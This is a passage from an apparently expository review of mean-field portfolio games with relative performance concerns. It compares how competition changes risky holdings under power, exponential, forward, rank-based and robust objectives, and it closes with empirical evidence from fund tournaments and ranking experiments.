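If premia are positive and no σ is negative, population exposure is positive, so the competition term has the same sign as 1 − δ. Competition therefore raises the holdings of agents with δ below 1, leaves those of log-utility agents (δ = 1) unchanged, and lowers those of agents with δ above 1.

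### Why the sign depends on risk tolerance

When agents compare themselves by ratio, an extra dollar raises an agent's score more when its rivals are poor. At θ = 1, it adds 1/50 to the score if average wealth is $50 but only 1/200 if average wealth is $200. This gives the agent a reason to prefer assets that pay off when its rivals do badly. But its score is already high then, and a risk-averse agent values a further increase less.

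For an agent with δ below 1, the second effect is stronger. Extra money is worth most to it when its rivals are rich, so it buys more of a stock that rises with their wealth, as a CARA agent does. For an agent with δ above 1, the first effect is stronger, and it buys less of such a stock. With log utility (δ = 1), the effects cancel because the logarithm of the score is log X − θ log G and the agent cannot influence G.

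Agents with δ above 1 hold less because a dollar adds more to their relative wealth after the market falls than after it rises. In the formula, they look like Hu and Zariphopoulou's homophilous agents, whose competition weights are negative, but unlike those agents, they don't want their rivals to do well.

If all agents are identical and trade one stock, each holds

δ/[1 + θ(δ − 1)] × μ/σ².

At θ = 1, this equals μ/σ² whatever the risk tolerance, so competition moves everyone towards the holding of a lone investor with log utility, which is 150% of wealth in this example. Agents with δ = 0.2 hold 30% without competition, 50% at θ = 0.5 and 150% at θ = 1. Agents with δ = 5 hold 750%, 250% and 150% at the same values of θ. Competition never reduced population exposure in the CARA game, but in this one it reduces exposure by four fifths when δ = 5 and θ = 1.

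Economists usually assume that relative risk aversion is above 1, so δ is below 1. For such agents, competition still increases risk-taking, but only up to a limit. For example, it can at most double the holding of identical agents with δ = 0.5, whereas CARA agents' holdings grow without limit as θ approaches 1.

### A short position in a shared stock

CARA agents short a stock with a positive premium only if their rivals trade something else. A CRRA agent may short the very stock its rivals are buying. When all agents trade one stock, the agent's effective risk tolerance is

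δ − θ(δ − 1)k, where k = δ̄/[1 + (average of θ(δ − 1))].

Take an agent with δ = 5 and θ = 0.9 in a population with an average risk tolerance of 2 and an average competition weight of 0.2. If the two are uncorrelated across the population, the average of θ(δ − 1) is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and k is 2/1.2, or about 1.67. The agent's effective risk tolerance is then

5 − 0.9 × 4 × 1.67 = −1.

With a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the agent shorts an amount of stock equal to 150% of its wealth. If it traded alone, it would hold 750% of its wealth in stock, and its rivals hold 250% on average. The short position costs the agent an average of 9% of its wealth a year, but it pays off when rivals are poor. If the stock suddenly fell by 20%, the rivals would lose about half their wealth while the agent gained 30%, and its score would rise to 2.4 times its previous value. If the stock rose by 20%, its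 score would fall by about half.

The certainty equivalent of the agent's score grows only about 0.9 percentage points a year faster with the short position than with no stock. If the agent held its Merton position of 750%, the certainty equivalent would grow about 32 percentage points a year more slowly than with the short position.

The table shows the fraction of wealth that different agents would hold in the same population.

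| Risk tolerance | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 138% | 188% |
| 1 | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| 2 | 300% | 175% | 75% |
| 5 | 750% | 250% | −150% |

In the last column, agents that tolerate more risk hold less stock. This reversal happens at any competition weight above 1/k, here 0.6. Lacker and Zariphopoulou relate it to work by Basak and Makarov on two competing managers with power utility. When a cautious manager is compared with its rivals, changes in their wealth add to the volatility it faces, and it may buy a lot of stock to limit its losses from falling behind.

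Lacker and Zariphopoulou explain the short positions by supposing that rivals have very high risk tolerance and hold so much stock that the agent cannot match them. That does not fit this example, in which the agent tolerates more risk than its rivals and would hold three times their average if it invested alone. A better explanation is that a dollar is worth more to the agent when its rivals are poor.

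The agent's choice also depends on how competitive its rivals are. If their average competition weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8, they would hold an average of 167% of their wealth in the stock instead of 250%, because their average risk tolerance is above 1. The agent would then have less to gain from betting against them, so it would hold 150% of its wealth in the stock instead of shorting it.

Such an agent would be unusual, since a lone investor with δ = 5 would borrow $650 for every $100 of its own in this market. Shorting in this example requires both extreme risk tolerance and strong competition. With δ = 5, the agent shorts only if its competition weight is above 0.75.

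### Why not use the ordinary average?

The geometric average keeps the mathematics simple. If each agent's wealth follows a lognormal distribution, so does the geometric average, and a single equation describes each agent's score. An arithmetic average of lognormal amounts is not lognormal, so no such equation describes the ratio of an agent's wealth to that average.

Subtracting the average causes a different problem because power utility is defined only for positive amounts. An agent that maximizes the power utility of X − θX̄ must always end with wealth above θX̄. At θ = 1, every agent would have to finish above the average, which is impossible.

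For θ below 1 and a single shared stock, each agent can buy Bäuerle and Göll's hedge, which costs θ times the average starting wealth, and invest the rest as a lone investor would. Suppose every agent starts with $100 and has a competition weight of 0.5, and that half have δ = 0.5 and half have δ = 1.5. Without competition, they would hold $75 and $225 of stock respectively, an average of $150. With competition, each puts $50 into a scaled-down copy of the average portfolio, which gives it $75 of stock, and invests the other $50 according to its own risk tolerance. The agents with δ = 0.5 then start with $112.50 of stock and those with δ = 1.5 with $187.50.

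Competition here pulls both groups' holdings towards the average and leaves the average unchanged. CARA agents with the same lone holdings and competition weight would hold $225 and $375. The results differ because a power-utility agent risks a fraction of the money left after hedging, so a larger hedge reduces its ordinary investment. A CARA agent risks the same sum on top of its hedge, regardless of the hedge's size. The rise in every holding therefore depends on both exponential utility and comparison with the average.

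### Forward utilities and log returns

Some objectives that look different still give the CRRA result. *Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* (Broux-Quemerais, Matoussi and Zhou, 2026) studies forward preferences, which agents update as time passes. The agents have power utility multiplied by a factor that can respond to market shocks, and they compare both wealth and consumption with geometric averages.

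If the factor responds to the common shock with strength b and to the agent's own shock with strength w, the best holding is

π = [δ(μ + σb + νw) + θ(1 − δ)σM]/(σ² + ν²).

The competition term again has the sign of 1 − δ when population exposure is positive. The changing preferences act like a change in the premium. An agent whose utility factor rises in good markets values money more at those times, so it buys more of the stock. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the premium is 30%, volatility is 100% and b is 0.5 for everyone. The term in brackets rises from 0.3 to 0.8, which makes every holding about 2.7 times as large. If b were negative enough, the term would also become negative, and both population exposure and the direction of the competition effect could reverse.

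In Broux-Quemerais and colleagues' formula, an agent's holding decreases as its competition weight rises if relative risk aversion is below 1, and increases if it is above 1. They write that the holding decreases, without limiting this to risk aversion below 1. How much agents value consumption does not affect their holdings.

*N-Player and Mean Field Games Among Fund Managers Considering Excess Logarithmic Returns* (Guan, Hu and Liang, 2025) applies exponential utility to a manager's log return minus θ times the average log return. Since the log return is the logarithm of wealth relative to its starting value, this is equivalent to power utility. A tolerance of δ in this objective corresponds to a CRRA risk tolerance of δ/(1 + δ), which is always below 1, so competition always has a positive effect. The paper calls δ risk aversion, but in its formulas a higher δ means greater risk tolerance.

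In this model, each manager can trade a public asset, such as an index fund, and a private stock. In a large population, competition raises the holding of the public asset and leaves the private holding unchanged. The public asset moves only with the common shock, so a manager can use it to hedge against rivals' gains without taking on more of the risk specific to its private stock. For identical managers with δ = 1 and θ = 0.5, and a public asset with a 6% premium and 20% volatility, competition raises the public holding by 25% of wealth.

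Once managers in the CARA game can trade an index, their own shocks therefore no longer limit competition. A manager may still short its private stock in this model if the index offers a higher return for the same common risk, but the manager would do so even without rivals.

Guan and colleagues also let managers maximize the mean excess log return minus γ/2 times its variance. For constant holdings, this is equivalent to their exponential objective with δ = 1/γ. Their published formula leaves out a factor of γ in the competition term, but the omission does not change that term's sign.

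### Risk aversion that depends on rank

In *Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion*, each agent maximizes the mean of its own final wealth minus the variance divided by 2γ, without subtracting the agents' average wealth. The average instead affects the agent's risk tolerance, γ, which is γ₁ for an agent above the average and a higher value, γ₂, for an agent at or below it. The model assumes that leaders are more cautious than laggards, based on research on people's behaviour.

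If γ never changed and the riskless rate were zero, the agent would hold γμ/σ² of a single stock. With a premium of 6%, a volatility of 20%, γ₁ = $50 and γ₂ = $150, this rule gives $75 for agents that are ahead and $225 for those behind. The equilibrium holdings can differ because the agent knows that its attitude to risk will change if it overtakes the average or falls behind, and that it would then want to abandon its earlier plan. The solution method therefore treats the agent at different times as different players, and an equilibrium is a plan that none of them would want to change.

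The main theorem proves that an equilibrium exists but gives no formula for the holdings. Whether comparison makes the population take more risk depends on how γ₁ and γ₂ compare with the agents' risk tolerance when they ignore each other. The model has no common shock, so CARA agents would ignore the average. The average still affects the choices of the agents in this model because each one's risk tolerance depends on whether it is above or below the average.

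### A target and a floor

Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan (2026), in *Mean field games with terminal state constraints*, consider agents that maximize the expected value of

X − (γ/2)(X − θX̄)²

and must finish with at least a fixed amount of wealth, c. The squared term penalizes an agent for being above θX̄ as well as for being below it.

Without the floor, and with one stock for all agents, their solution is equivalent to holding

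(μ/σ²) × (B − X), where B = 1/[γ(1 − θ)]

and X is the agent's current wealth. B acts as a target. The further an agent is below it, the more stock it holds, so it buys more after a loss. A CARA agent would not change its holding. If the agent's wealth is above the target, it shorts the stock, because at that point more wealth would lower its score.

A higher competition weight raises the target and therefore the signed holding. In Campi and colleagues' simulations, agents start with wealth of 5, and the stock has a premium of 10% and a volatility of 20%. With γ = 0.5 and no floor, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the initial position from a short position of 117% of wealth to a long position of 150%. With γ = 2, the same change only reduces the short position from 217% to 150%, so the agent has less money at stake even though its signed holding has risen.

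The agents take short positions at γ = 2 because their wealth is above the target. Campi and colleagues describe these positions as an effort to protect wealth, but shorting a stock with a positive premium loses money on average. The simulations with separate stocks and a floor of 4.5 are consistent with this reading, with average final wealth below 5 in three of the four cases. It is higher, at 5.16, only when γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.75.

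The floor does not reverse the effect of θ in the simulations, but it makes agents reduce their positions as their wealth approaches it, especially near the end of the period. An agent with wealth of 5 can afford to lose only 0.5. As in the CARA game, Campi and colleagues find that agents hold larger risky positions when they all trade one stock than when each trades its own.

### Prizes for rank

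Many contests reward an agent for its rank, regardless of its margin. Guan and colleagues note that funds are mostly ranked by their returns over a fixed period and that investors then put their money into those at the top. According to Lacker and Zariphopoulou, earlier models of competing fund managers mostly had two managers and few trading periods, and some rewarded performance relative to a critical threshold.

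Two agents are enough to show why a lead matters. Suppose that one prize goes to the agent with more money at the end, and that the premium is zero. If the leader is ahead by d and the difference in their wealth will change by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of s, the leader wins with probability

Φ(d/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a lead of $10 and s = $5, the leader wins 98% of the time. With s = $40, it wins only 60% of the time. The leader therefore wants their relative wealth to vary as little as possible, while the laggard wants it to vary as much as possible.

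When both agents trade the same stock, s depends only on the difference between their holdings. The leader can secure the prize by copying the laggard, and the laggard can win only by holding a different amount, so if both choose fixed holdings at the same time, no pair of holdings is an equilibrium. The agents therefore have to be unpredictable. A laggard may short a stock with a positive premium just because the leader is likely to own it, whereas a CARA agent shorts to keep its score close to its rivals'.

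If the agents trade separate stocks, the leader cannot copy the laggard's own shock. The leader can only reduce its own risk, while the laggard takes as much risk as it can.

### A contest with many agents

Rank prizes can create risk-taking in a large population even if no agent starts behind. Suppose each agent starts with $100, cannot go into debt and can make any fair bet, independently of the others. Such bets are possible if each agent trades its own volatile stock with a zero premium and can change its holding over time. The agents care only about a prize that goes to the top fraction p of the population.

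In equilibrium, every agent takes a fair bet that turns its $100 into $100/p with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The share of agents that win is therefore p, as required. No agent can do better, because no fair bet gives it a greater chance of reaching $100/p.

| Who receives the prize | Final wealth of winners | Final wealth of losers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
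| Everyone except the bottom 10% | $111 | $0 | $33 |
| The top half | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| The top 10% | $1,000 | $0 | $300 |

An agent that reaches the winning level stops betting so that it keeps its place. An agent below that level keeps betting until it either reaches it or loses everything, because finishing with less earns no prize. Risk aversion does not change this, because there are only two outcomes and any agent that prefers the prize to no prize maximizes its chance of winning.

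CARA agents would take no risk in this market, because it offers no premium and has no common shock to hedge. But agents that compete for rank can overtake each other only if their wealth moves differently. If they all held the same amount of one stock, their wealth would rise and fall together.

Spreading the rewards over all ranks reduces the gambling. If the prize increases in proportion to rank, there is an equilibrium in which final wealth is uniformly distributed between $0 and $200, with a standard deviation of $58. An agent that also cared about its own wealth, or had to pay for its losses, would have further reason to take less risk.

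### How the objectives compare

The table shows the effect of competition on the signed holding, except in the last row, which shows its effect on the variability of relative wealth. Unless otherwise noted, premia are positive and the agents' stocks tend to rise together.

| Objective | Effect of competition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility of X − θX̄ | Higher | The agent's stock moves with average wealth |
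| Power utility of X/G^θ | Higher, zero or lower | δ below, equal to or above 1 |
| Power utility of X − θX̄ | Towards the population's average | One shared stock, equal starting wealth and competition weights below 1 |
| Forward power utility | Higher, zero or lower | δ below, equal to or above 1, and positive population exposure |
| Exponential utility of excess log return | Higher for the public asset, zero for the private stock | Large population |
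| Mean and variance with peer-based risk aversion | Lower for leaders, higher for laggards | Assumed in the objective; no common shock |
| Squared distance from θX̄, with a wealth floor | Higher, though sometimes only a smaller short position | Found in simulations |
| Prize for rank | Lower for leaders, higher for laggards | Agents care only about the prize |

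## What changes when prices respond or the market is uncertain?

In most of the games so far, agents can buy as much stock as they like without changing its premium. If the supply of stock is limited, they can't all hold more of it, and competition lowers the premium instead. Uncertainty about the market matters less. It usually leaves the effect of competition intact when there is one shared stock, but it can have surprising results when there are several.

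### A fixed supply of one stock

Suppose that CARA agents trade a single stock and that the supply of it is worth s dollars per agent. At a premium of μ, the average agent wants to hold δ̄/(1 − θ̄) × μ/σ². Supply equals demand when this amount is s, so the premium must be

μ = (1 − θ̄)σ²s/δ̄.

With s = $150, an average risk tolerance of $100 and a volatility of 20%, the premium is 6% if the agents ignore each other, 3% if their average competition weight is 0.5 and zero if it is 1. Putting this premium into an agent's own demand gives its holding:

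π = s[(1 − θ̄)δ/δ̄ + θ].

Identical agents therefore hold $150 each, whatever their competition weight. Population exposure stays at $30 because the agents together hold all the stock.

A lower premium means a higher price today. Suppose a share will be worth $106 on average in a year, with a standard deviation of $20, and there are 1.5 shares per agent. The price today is then $106 − $6(1 − θ̄). The last column of the table is for an owner who cares only about absolute wealth, has a risk tolerance of $100 and buys 1.5 shares at that price.

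| Competition weight | Price today | Expected gain per share | Buyer's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| 0.5 | $103.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| 0.8 | $104.80 | $1.20 | −$2.70 |
| 1 | $106.00 | $0 | −$4.50 |

The buyer loses much less than at a fixed premium, where a weight of 0.8 cost the owner $67.50 a year. Competition here moves money from later buyers to earlier owners, and someone who already owned the 1.5 shares and keeps them loses nothing, since the shares pay the same as before.

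Espinosa and Touzi concluded from their fixed-price model that concern for relative performance encourages bubbles. When the stock's supply is fixed and its price can adjust, the price does rise, which supports part of that claim. But as long as the average weight on relative performance is at most 1, the price never exceeds the stock's expected payoff, so the agents aren't overpaying. The price rises because they stop demanding payment for risk.

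### Who ends up with the stock

Competition can still change who bears the risk. An agent's holding differs from the average by

π − s = s[(1 − θ̄)(δ/δ̄ − 1) + (θ − θ̄)].

The term θ − θ̄ moves stock from less competitive agents to more competitive ones. If all agents are equally risk-tolerant, and half have a weight of 0.8 and half have 0.2, the more competitive agents hold $195 each and the others $105. The other term gives bold agents more than the average and cautious ones less. It shrinks as θ̄ rises, so competition moves stock from bold agents to cautious ones. For example, agents with risk tolerances of $50 and $150 hold $75 and $225 without competition, but $112.50 and $187.50 if everyone has a weight of 0.5.

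When prices respond, rivals affect even an agent that ignores them. At a fixed premium, an agent with θ = 0 keeps its Merton position in any population. If the supply is fixed and the rivals' average weight rises from 0 to 0.5, the premium halves and this agent sells half its stock. Its certainty equivalent falls from $4.50 to about $1.13 a year. Setting an agent's weight to zero still protects its owner from excessive risk, but not from the lower premium.

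Competing agents may be only a small part of the market. Suppose they make up a tenth of investors and compare themselves only with each other, while the rest care about absolute wealth. Everyone has a risk tolerance of $100, and the supply is again $150 per investor.

| Weight among the competing tenth | Premium | Holding of each competing agent | Holding of each other investor | Competing agents' holding at a fixed 6% premium |
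|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | $273 | $136 | $300 |
| 0.8 | 4.3% | $536 | $107 | $750 |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | $789 | $79 | $1,500 |
| 1 | 0% | $1,500 | $0 | no equilibrium |

At moderate weights, the fixed-premium formula is a good guide to what a small group will hold. At high weights, the falling premium limits the group's demand, but the group still takes on several times its ordinary share of the market's risk.

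### When each agent has its own stock

Now suppose that identical agents each trade a separate stock, that each stock has a supply of s and that no outsider can hold it. The premium on every stock must then be

μ = s[(1 − θ)σ² + ν²]/δ.

With σ = 16%, ν = 12% and the same supply and risk tolerance as before, the premium falls from 6% at θ = 0 to 4.1% at θ = 0.5 and 2.2% at θ = 1. Competition removes the payment for common risk but not for own risk. Standard asset pricing theory predicts the opposite, because investors who can spread their money over many stocks need no payment for the risks specific to each one.

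A fixed supply also limits the shorting described earlier. If only one group of agents can trade a stock, there is no one outside the group to buy it from them, so they cannot be short on average, however much the stock tends to fall when rivals gain. The stock's premium has to rise until the agents are willing to hold it. For a few agents in this market whose stocks have σ = −16%, the required premium rises from 6% to 7.9% as everyone's competition weight increases from 0 to 0.5.

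### Fujii's market-clearing model

Fujii derives the premium in a more complex market, where agents can trade repeatedly. The agents are trading desks at banks, hedge funds and insurers. Each desk has exponential utility and compares itself with the average of its peers. It may also have a liability, such as a derivative sold to a client, whose size depends on the stock price, economic conditions and the desk's own circumstances. An outside flow of orders determines how much stock the desks must hold in total.

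The stock price follows a binomial tree, rising or falling by a set percentage at each step. Today's price and the size of the moves are given, so only the probability of a rise can adjust to balance supply and demand. The numerical examples use 48 steps over two years, a volatility of 15% and a riskless rate of 2.5%. Each step moves the price up or down by about 3%, and the stock grows at the riskless rate on average if the chance of a rise is 50.9%. A yearly premium of 6% over that rate corresponds to a chance of about 55%.

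Fujii solves for the equilibrium backwards from the last step. At each step, the desks choose their best holdings given the average they expect, the actual average has to match that expectation, and the probability of a rise has to make the average equal the supply. Without liabilities, each desk's holding is the expression for π given above. With liabilities, each desk also hedges, but only the part of its liability that differs from its peers', because the desks cannot all buy the same protection from one another.

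Fujii proves that exactly one market-clearing equilibrium exists for any average competition weight, including 1. If the premium is fixed and positive, a single-stock market has no equilibrium at an average weight of 1, because every agent wants to hold more than the average. With no premium and no liabilities, each agent wants to match the average, so any average is consistent with equilibrium and the supply of the stock determines which one occurs.

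The result also holds for average weights above 1, where the premium becomes negative. Suppose every agent has a weight of 1.5 and the supply is $150 of stock per agent. Each agent's objective subtracts the gains on $225 of stock while the agent holds only $150, so its score is exposed to the market as if it were $75 short. The agent chooses to hold exactly $150 only if the stock loses 3% a year on average. The price is higher than the expected payoff, as in a bubble, but only because a dollar of average gains lowers each agent's score by more than a dollar of its own gains raises it.

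In the numerical examples, the distribution of the stock price two years ahead shifts steadily lower as the weight rises from −0.2 to 1.3. Because the tree fixes today's price, a lower premium can appear only as slower growth. In an example without liabilities, the expected price grows at exactly the riskless rate when the weight is 1, and more slowly when the weight is higher. The typical size of the desks' positions changes smoothly with the weight, with no jump at 1.

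### Networks of comparison

Traders often compare themselves with a particular group instead of the whole market. Fujii divides the desks into populations and gives each desk a separate weight on the average wealth of every population. There is usually still exactly one market-clearing equilibrium. This requires the populations' total effective risk tolerance to be nonzero, which is always true if no weight is negative and each population's weights add up to less than 1.

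If the feedback around one closed loop of comparisons reaches full strength, an equilibrium still exists under two further conditions, but with two such loops there is generally none. For example, if hedge funds care only about beating other hedge funds and insurers only about beating other insurers, each group can be in equilibrium only at one particular premium, which depends on its liabilities. If those premia differ, the two groups cannot both be in equilibrium at the same price.

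Small differences in whose performance agents compare themselves with can have large effects. In one of Fujii's examples, two equally large populations have no liabilities. Population A puts weight a on its own average and 0.1 on population B's, while B puts weight a on its own average and ignores A. At a = 1, B holds no stock and A holds all of it. This happens because B can be in equilibrium only if the premium is zero. A's average holding must then equal itself plus a tenth of B's, so B must hold nothing.

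The imbalance grows gradually at lower weights. In a simpler market with a constant premium and equal risk tolerances, A's holding is 1 + 0.1/(1 − a) times B's. A therefore holds 1.2 times as much as B at a = 0.5, twice as much at 0.9 and three times as much at 0.95.

In another example, one population has 30% of the desks and the other has 70%, and each desk puts a weight of 0.4 on the other population. The larger population is more risk-tolerant and has bigger liabilities to hedge, so its desks take larger positions when all desks put low weights on their own populations. Once those weights exceed 0.6, bringing each desk's total weight above 1, the smaller population's desks take the larger positions.

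### Trades that push prices further

Fujii's agents ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable for small traders. In Bäuerle and Göll's model, where CARA agents switch from buying to shorting, investors take this effect into account. A similar switch occurs in a large population if buying keeps pushing the price up. Suppose that each dollar of average holding adds a to the stock's yearly return for as long as the agents hold it. Identical agents then hold

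π = δμ/[(1 − θ)σ² − δa].

With a premium of 6%, a volatility of 20%, δ = $100 and a equal to 0.01 percentage points, agents that ignore each other hold $200, compared with $150 without price impact. At a competition weight θ of 0.5, they hold $600 instead of $300. Competition and this kind of price impact therefore reinforce each other. The formula's denominator reaches zero when a is 0.04 percentage points without competition, and when a is 0.02 percentage points at θ = 0.5. For larger a, the formula gives a short position, in which the agents profit from a fall that their own selling causes.

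In this setting, buying raises later returns, which makes more buying attractive, whereas with a fixed supply it would raise the price once and lower later returns. An equilibrium with everyone short also needs outsiders who keep buying a falling stock from the agents, so it is hard to see how it could last.

### Planning for the worst case

So far the agents have known the premium and the volatilities, but in the model by Du and colleagues they know only a range for each. Each agent judges its strategy by the values in those ranges that would be worst for it. Agents that trade the same stock must face the same values, so an equilibrium requires one set of values to be the worst for all of them.

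To find the worst case, let k be an agent's holding minus θ times the part of the average holding that is in the agent's own stock, and let H be average wealth's exposure to the common shock through all other stocks. The common shock moves the agent's score by σk − θH, and the stock's own shock moves it by νk. In equilibrium k is positive, so the lowest premium and the highest own volatility ν are always the worst. The worst common volatility σ is always the end of its range that makes the square of σk − θH larger.

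With a single stock, H is zero and the highest volatility is the worst case, as it would be for a lone investor. Suppose the premium is between 4% and 8%, the volatility is between 15% and 25%, and the stock has no shock of its own. A lone agent with δ = $100 then holds $64, compared with $150 if it knew that the premium was 6% and the volatility 20%. A competition weight of 0.5 doubles both holdings, to $128 and $300.

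With several stocks, low common volatility may hurt a strongly competitive agent more than high common volatility. The agent's stock then barely moves with the market, so it is a poor hedge against rivals' gains. Du and colleagues instead explain that low volatility can make it harder to beat the average. The formula supports the hedging explanation, since the agent is worst off when σk is far below θH.

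They illustrate this in symbols with two stocks that have the same ranges. Half the agents trade stock 1 and compete with a weight of θ, and the other half trade stock 2 and ignore their rivals. For a numerical version, suppose that the lowest premium is 6%, the common volatility is between 10% and 20%, and the highest own volatility is 20%. Agents in stock 1 have a risk tolerance of $100, and those in stock 2 have $500. Each agent in stock 2 holds $375, which makes H $37.50.

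| Competition weight in stock 1 | Worst common volatility for stock 1 | Holding of stock 1 | Holding if the agents always assumed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $75 | $75 |
| 0.4 | 20% | $141 | $141 |
| 0.8 | 10% | $300 | $250 |
| 1 | 10% | $390 | $338 |

At a weight of 0.8, agents who plan for the worst hold a fifth more stock than they would if they assumed high volatility. Low volatility makes each dollar of stock a weaker hedge but also a less risky investment, and here the lower risk has the larger effect. The two stocks have identical ranges, but the agents in stock 1 plan for a common volatility of 10% and those in stock 2 for 20%.

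The paper's general condition implies that, in this example, high volatility is the worst case for weights up to 0.48 and low volatility is the worst case for weights of 0.69 or more. The formulas printed with the two-stock example would give 0.35 and 0.60, but they do not follow from that condition. Between 0.48 and 0.69, neither choice is stable, because if the agents plan for high volatility, their holdings make low volatility worse, and if they plan for low volatility, high volatility becomes worse. A stock traded by some agents with a weight of 0.4 and others with 0.8 has the same problem, because high volatility is worse for the first group and low volatility is worse for the second.

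Low volatility is the worst case in this example only if the agents in stock 2 are more risk-tolerant than those in stock 1. Otherwise, the agents in stock 2 hold too little to threaten the others.

Sharing a few stocks also makes a large population behave like a small one. With only two stocks, the shocks specific to each don't cancel out, even if a thousand agents trade them. If identical agents are spread evenly over K stocks with known parameters, each holds as much as it would in a group of K agents with a separate stock each. In the earlier example with σ = 16%, ν = 12% and a weight of 0.5, a thousand agents in two stocks would hold $254 each, instead of the $221 they would hold if each had a separate stock.

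### Learning the premium from prices

Agents can start with a guess about the premium and update it as they watch the price, instead of planning for the worst. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information and related mean field games*, study this for a single stock with a known volatility and an unknown but constant expected return. All agents begin with the same beliefs and see the same prices, so they always share the same estimate and don't need to infer what their rivals know.

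If the objective subtracts θ times the average wealth, each agent's equilibrium holding is

lone holding + θ/(1 − θ) × average lone holding,

where the lone holding is what an agent with the same beliefs would choose without rivals. Learning changes the lone holding but not the factor θ/(1 − θ). For identical CARA agents, competition still multiplies every holding by 1/(1 − θ).

A lone agent holds less stock than its current estimate of the premium would justify by itself. A price rise makes the agents richer and also raises their estimate of the premium, and a price fall does the reverse, so the stock is riskier over a long period. The calculation is simple if beliefs follow a normal distribution, although the paper assumes that the expected return lies between two positive limits. Suppose the agents expect a premium of 6%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and invest for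 ten years in a stock with a volatility of 20%. With δ = $100, a lone agent then starts with $107 of stock instead of the $150 that the 6% estimate would justify by itself. At a competition weight of 0.5, each agent starts with $214.

The holdings also change over time. If the stock gains 26% in the first year, 20 points more than expected, a lone agent's best holding rises to $126 and a competitive agent's to $251. The gain has already lifted their stock to about $135 and $270, so both sell a little. If they knew the premium, they would sell the whole gain to keep the same sum in the stock. Since they have to estimate it, they keep about two thirds of the gain, mainly because the stock's rise has increased their estimate. The competitive agent keeps twice as many dollars of the gain as the lone agent.

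The multiplier is constant only because the comparison is linear. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou also consider objectives that subtract a nonlinear function of average wealth. For example, the penalty might be small when the average rises slightly and much larger when it rises a lot. The size of the hedge then depends on the average wealth and on the price history from which the agents learn, so learning affects the competition term. They leave open the case in which each agent also has a stock of its own.

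If the supply of stock is fixed, identical agents cannot all change their number of shares after news. The price has to move until they are content with the shares they already have. For a share with a normally distributed payoff D, a riskless rate of zero and n shares per agent, the price at any time is

E[D] − (1 − θ)n × Var[D]/δ,

where the mean and variance reflect what the agents have learned by then. News that raises the expected payoff by $1 and leaves the variance unchanged raises the price by $1 at any competition weight below 1. So although competition makes the agents' demand at a given price respond more strongly to news, it does not make the price itself react more strongly.

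## Do people take more risk when they are compared with their peers?

People who have fallen behind their peers often take more risk, but it is less clear that comparison makes people take more risk on average. Most of the evidence comes from fund managers who compete for new clients and from experiments in which people see how others are doing.

The CARA model makes three predictions that this evidence could contradict. If everyone trades the same stock and its premium is positive, comparing people with their peers should make them all hold more of it. Whether someone is ahead of or behind the others should not affect how much they hold. And people whose rivals lose money when the stock rises should hold less of it, or even short it.

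### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, with data from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind their peers at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead.

In the magazine *strategy+business*, researchers explain that they treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. Fund managers who are behind have little to lose from a gamble, although a disastrous loss might get them fired. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new money tends to go to the fund with the best relative performance in a calendar year, so reaching the top is worth much more than climbing from last place to the middle.

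This resembles a prize for rank more than a reward for distance from the average. Managers with CARA utility would ignore their mid-year standing, so the finding is evidence against fund managers having CARA utility. It provides little evidence about whether competition makes them short stocks, because a short position adds as much volatility as a long position of the same size.

Later studies have had mixed results, and in some periods the leading funds raised their risk more than the trailing funds. The original study estimated volatility from monthly returns, and an estimate from five monthly returns is typically off by about 35%. Daily returns over the same five months would reduce the error to about 7%. Busse later found no tournament pattern in daily returns and attributed the earlier result to biased monthly estimates of volatility.

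Sorting funds by their mid-year returns can also create the pattern by itself. After a strong first half, many of the leading funds happen to have been taking more risk than usual. If their risk then returns to normal, they seem to have become cautious, and the lagging funds look bold by comparison. A fund's volatility can also change when its manager does nothing, because the stocks it owns become more or less volatile.

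Fear of dismissal can reverse the pattern. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele found that when managers have more reason to worry about their jobs than about bonuses, those who are behind at mid-year cut their risk relative to the leaders, and that they raise it when jobs are safer. This is consistent with rank incentives if the managers who cut risk are below average but still above the level at which they would lose their jobs, because they then have a position to protect, as leaders do.

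### Ranking finance professionals

Experiments can avoid many of these problems because the researchers decide who sees a ranking. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the main experiment, 252 professionals made investment decisions over eight periods. Each started with €90 and had a one in five chance of being paid their final wealth in cash.

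Participants divided their wealth between a safe asset that returned 1.5% per period and a risky one with an average return of 3.6% and a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to put up to 200% of their wealth in the risky asset but could not short it. Some groups of six saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and rank after each period. In one version of the experiment, this ranking did not affect pay.

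Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021), in *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, reused the data from the unranked groups and the groups with an unpaid ranking. They added groups in which everyone in the room would learn who had finished first or last. In total, they analyzed data from 864 students and 330 professionals. The table gives the average share of wealth in the risky asset, adjusted for past returns.

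| What participants saw | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking or announcement | 74% | 97% |
| Anonymous ranking | 79% | 105% |
| Public announcement of the loser | 82% | not tested |
| Public announcement of the winner | 91% | not tested |
| Anonymous ranking and announcement of the loser | 91% | 101% |
| Anonymous ranking and announcement of the winner | 105% | 96% |

Among students, the three averages of 91% or more are significantly higher than the average without any comparison. None of the differences among professionals is statistically significant. Publicity therefore seems to matter more to students than to professionals.

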